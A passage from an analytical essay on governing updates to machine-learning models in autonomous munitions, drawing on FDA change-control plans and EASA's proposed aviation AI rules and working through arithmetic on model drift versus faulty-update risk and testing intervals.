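The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a similar method for AI-enabled medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's latest guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make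 the listed changes without new applications. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require a new application.

An army would find such a plan harder to write. A company whose software reads medical scans can foresee many of the changes it will want, such as support for a new scanner. The munition's engineers can't include next month's disguise in their plan, because the enemy may not have invented it yet. They would have to describe a class of changes, and the broader the class, the less assurance advance approval would give. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturers it regulates, whereas a defence ministry would often be approving its own plan.

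### Europe's proposed rules for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning in operation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed requirements for AI in aviation, which are not yet law. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, the agency says it does not permit online learning in certified environments "at this stage". Developers must train models offline and update them through controlled, documented changes. Operators must monitor the models in service for worsening performance and new risks.

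EASA is cautious about frozen models too. In its March 2024 guidance, the agency asks for "learning assurance", which is systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar data. EASA said it would not initially accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, because there was not yet a way to meet some of its requirements for them.

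EASA (2026) opened a draft of the next version for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation that may operate with no person present. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and suggested asking applicants how they would detect drift after deployment. An autonomous munition would resemble the most independent level of automation in EASA's scheme, at which a system acts without supervision. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects such systems to be approved in 2050.

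Civil aviation is an imperfect guide to war. Airlines have no enemy trying to deceive their systems, so they usually lose less than an army does by waiting for a tested update. EASA's proposal therefore can't settle whether the benefits of freezing a weapon's model outweigh the drawbacks, but it suggests that an agency with long experience of certifying aircraft is not yet ready to certify one that learns in operation.

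### Weighing an old model against a bad update

How often to update a frozen model depends on two risks. An old model makes more mistakes as the world changes, and a new one may contain a fault. Suppose drift adds one wrongful engagement per 10,000 encounters each month, and an update removes all the drift that has built up. Suppose also that each update has a 2% chance of causing one wrongful engagement per 100 encounters for a month, until engineers correct it. The expected harm from an update over that month is:

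2% × 1 in 100 = 2 in 10,000

After one month, drift has added only one in 10,000, so an update would cause more harm than it prevented over the following month. After two months the harm caused and the harm prevented would be equal, and after that an update would prevent more harm than it caused.

If testing catches nine in ten bad updates, the chance of releasing one falls to 0.2%, and the expected harm falls to 0.2 in 10,000. Drift causes that much harm in about six days, so an update is worthwhile after that.

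Six days is the break-even point for a single update. An army that updated every six days would take the risk five times a month. If T is the number of months between updates, and c is the expected harm from each update in wrongful engagements per 10,000 encounters, then:

average extra rate per 10,000 encounters = T/2 + c/T

T/2 is the average drift between updates, and c/T is the risk from the updates themselves. The calculation assumes that a fault lasts its full month even if engineers release another version in the meantime.

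| Time between updates | Extra wrongful engagements per 10,000, no testing | The same, if testing catches nine in ten bad updates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 19 days | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 months | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The best interval is √(2c), which gives two months without testing and about 19 days with it. Slower drift would make the interval longer. If drift were a tenth as fast, the best interval with testing would be two months.

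These figures assume that testing takes no time. But a version that spends a month in testing is a month out of date when it is released, which adds one in 10,000 to the average. If the army released a tested version every month, the average would be 1.7 in 10,000, only a little better than the 2.0 for releasing an untested version every two months. If testing took two days and caught as many faults, the best average would be about 0.7. Once testers can catch most bad updates, the main limit is how long testing takes.

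Testers can find the worst faults quickly. A version that errs once in 100 encounters has a 90% chance of at least one error in about 230 realistic trials, which take less than six hours at 1,000 a day. The trials must include the kind of object that triggers the fault. Showing that a version meets the munition's standard of no more than one error in 10,000 encounters takes a month at that speed, and by then drift alone would have raised the error rate to that limit. With drift this fast, the army would need a quicker way to show that a new version is safe, such as checking only the cases where it disagrees with a well-tested predecessor.

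The same sum shows how safe online learning would have to be. If a fleet pooled its lessons once a day and used them without testing, drift would almost disappear, but there would be 30 updates a month. To match the best schedule with testing, each update could have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of introducing the same kind of fault. Small daily changes may well be safer than a full retraining, but an army would need evidence that they met this limit.

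Harm can also arrive suddenly, which an average doesn't show. Fifty munitions with 20 encounters a day each would together meet 30,000 objects in a month. Over that month, drift that adds one wrongful engagement per 10,000 encounters would cause three more, while a bad update would cause 300 more. Trying each version on three munitions for five days, with an operator confirming every dive, would expose most such faults before they reached the other 47. The delay adds about 0.17 wrongful engagements per 10,000 encounters, which seems a reasonable trade for keeping most bad updates out of the full fleet.

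The rate of drift also determines when a frozen version expires. If a version makes 0.4 wrongful engagements per 10,000 encounters when its data is fresh, drift raises that rate to the limit of one in 10,000 after 18 days. If no tested replacement is ready by then, the munition should stay on the ground.
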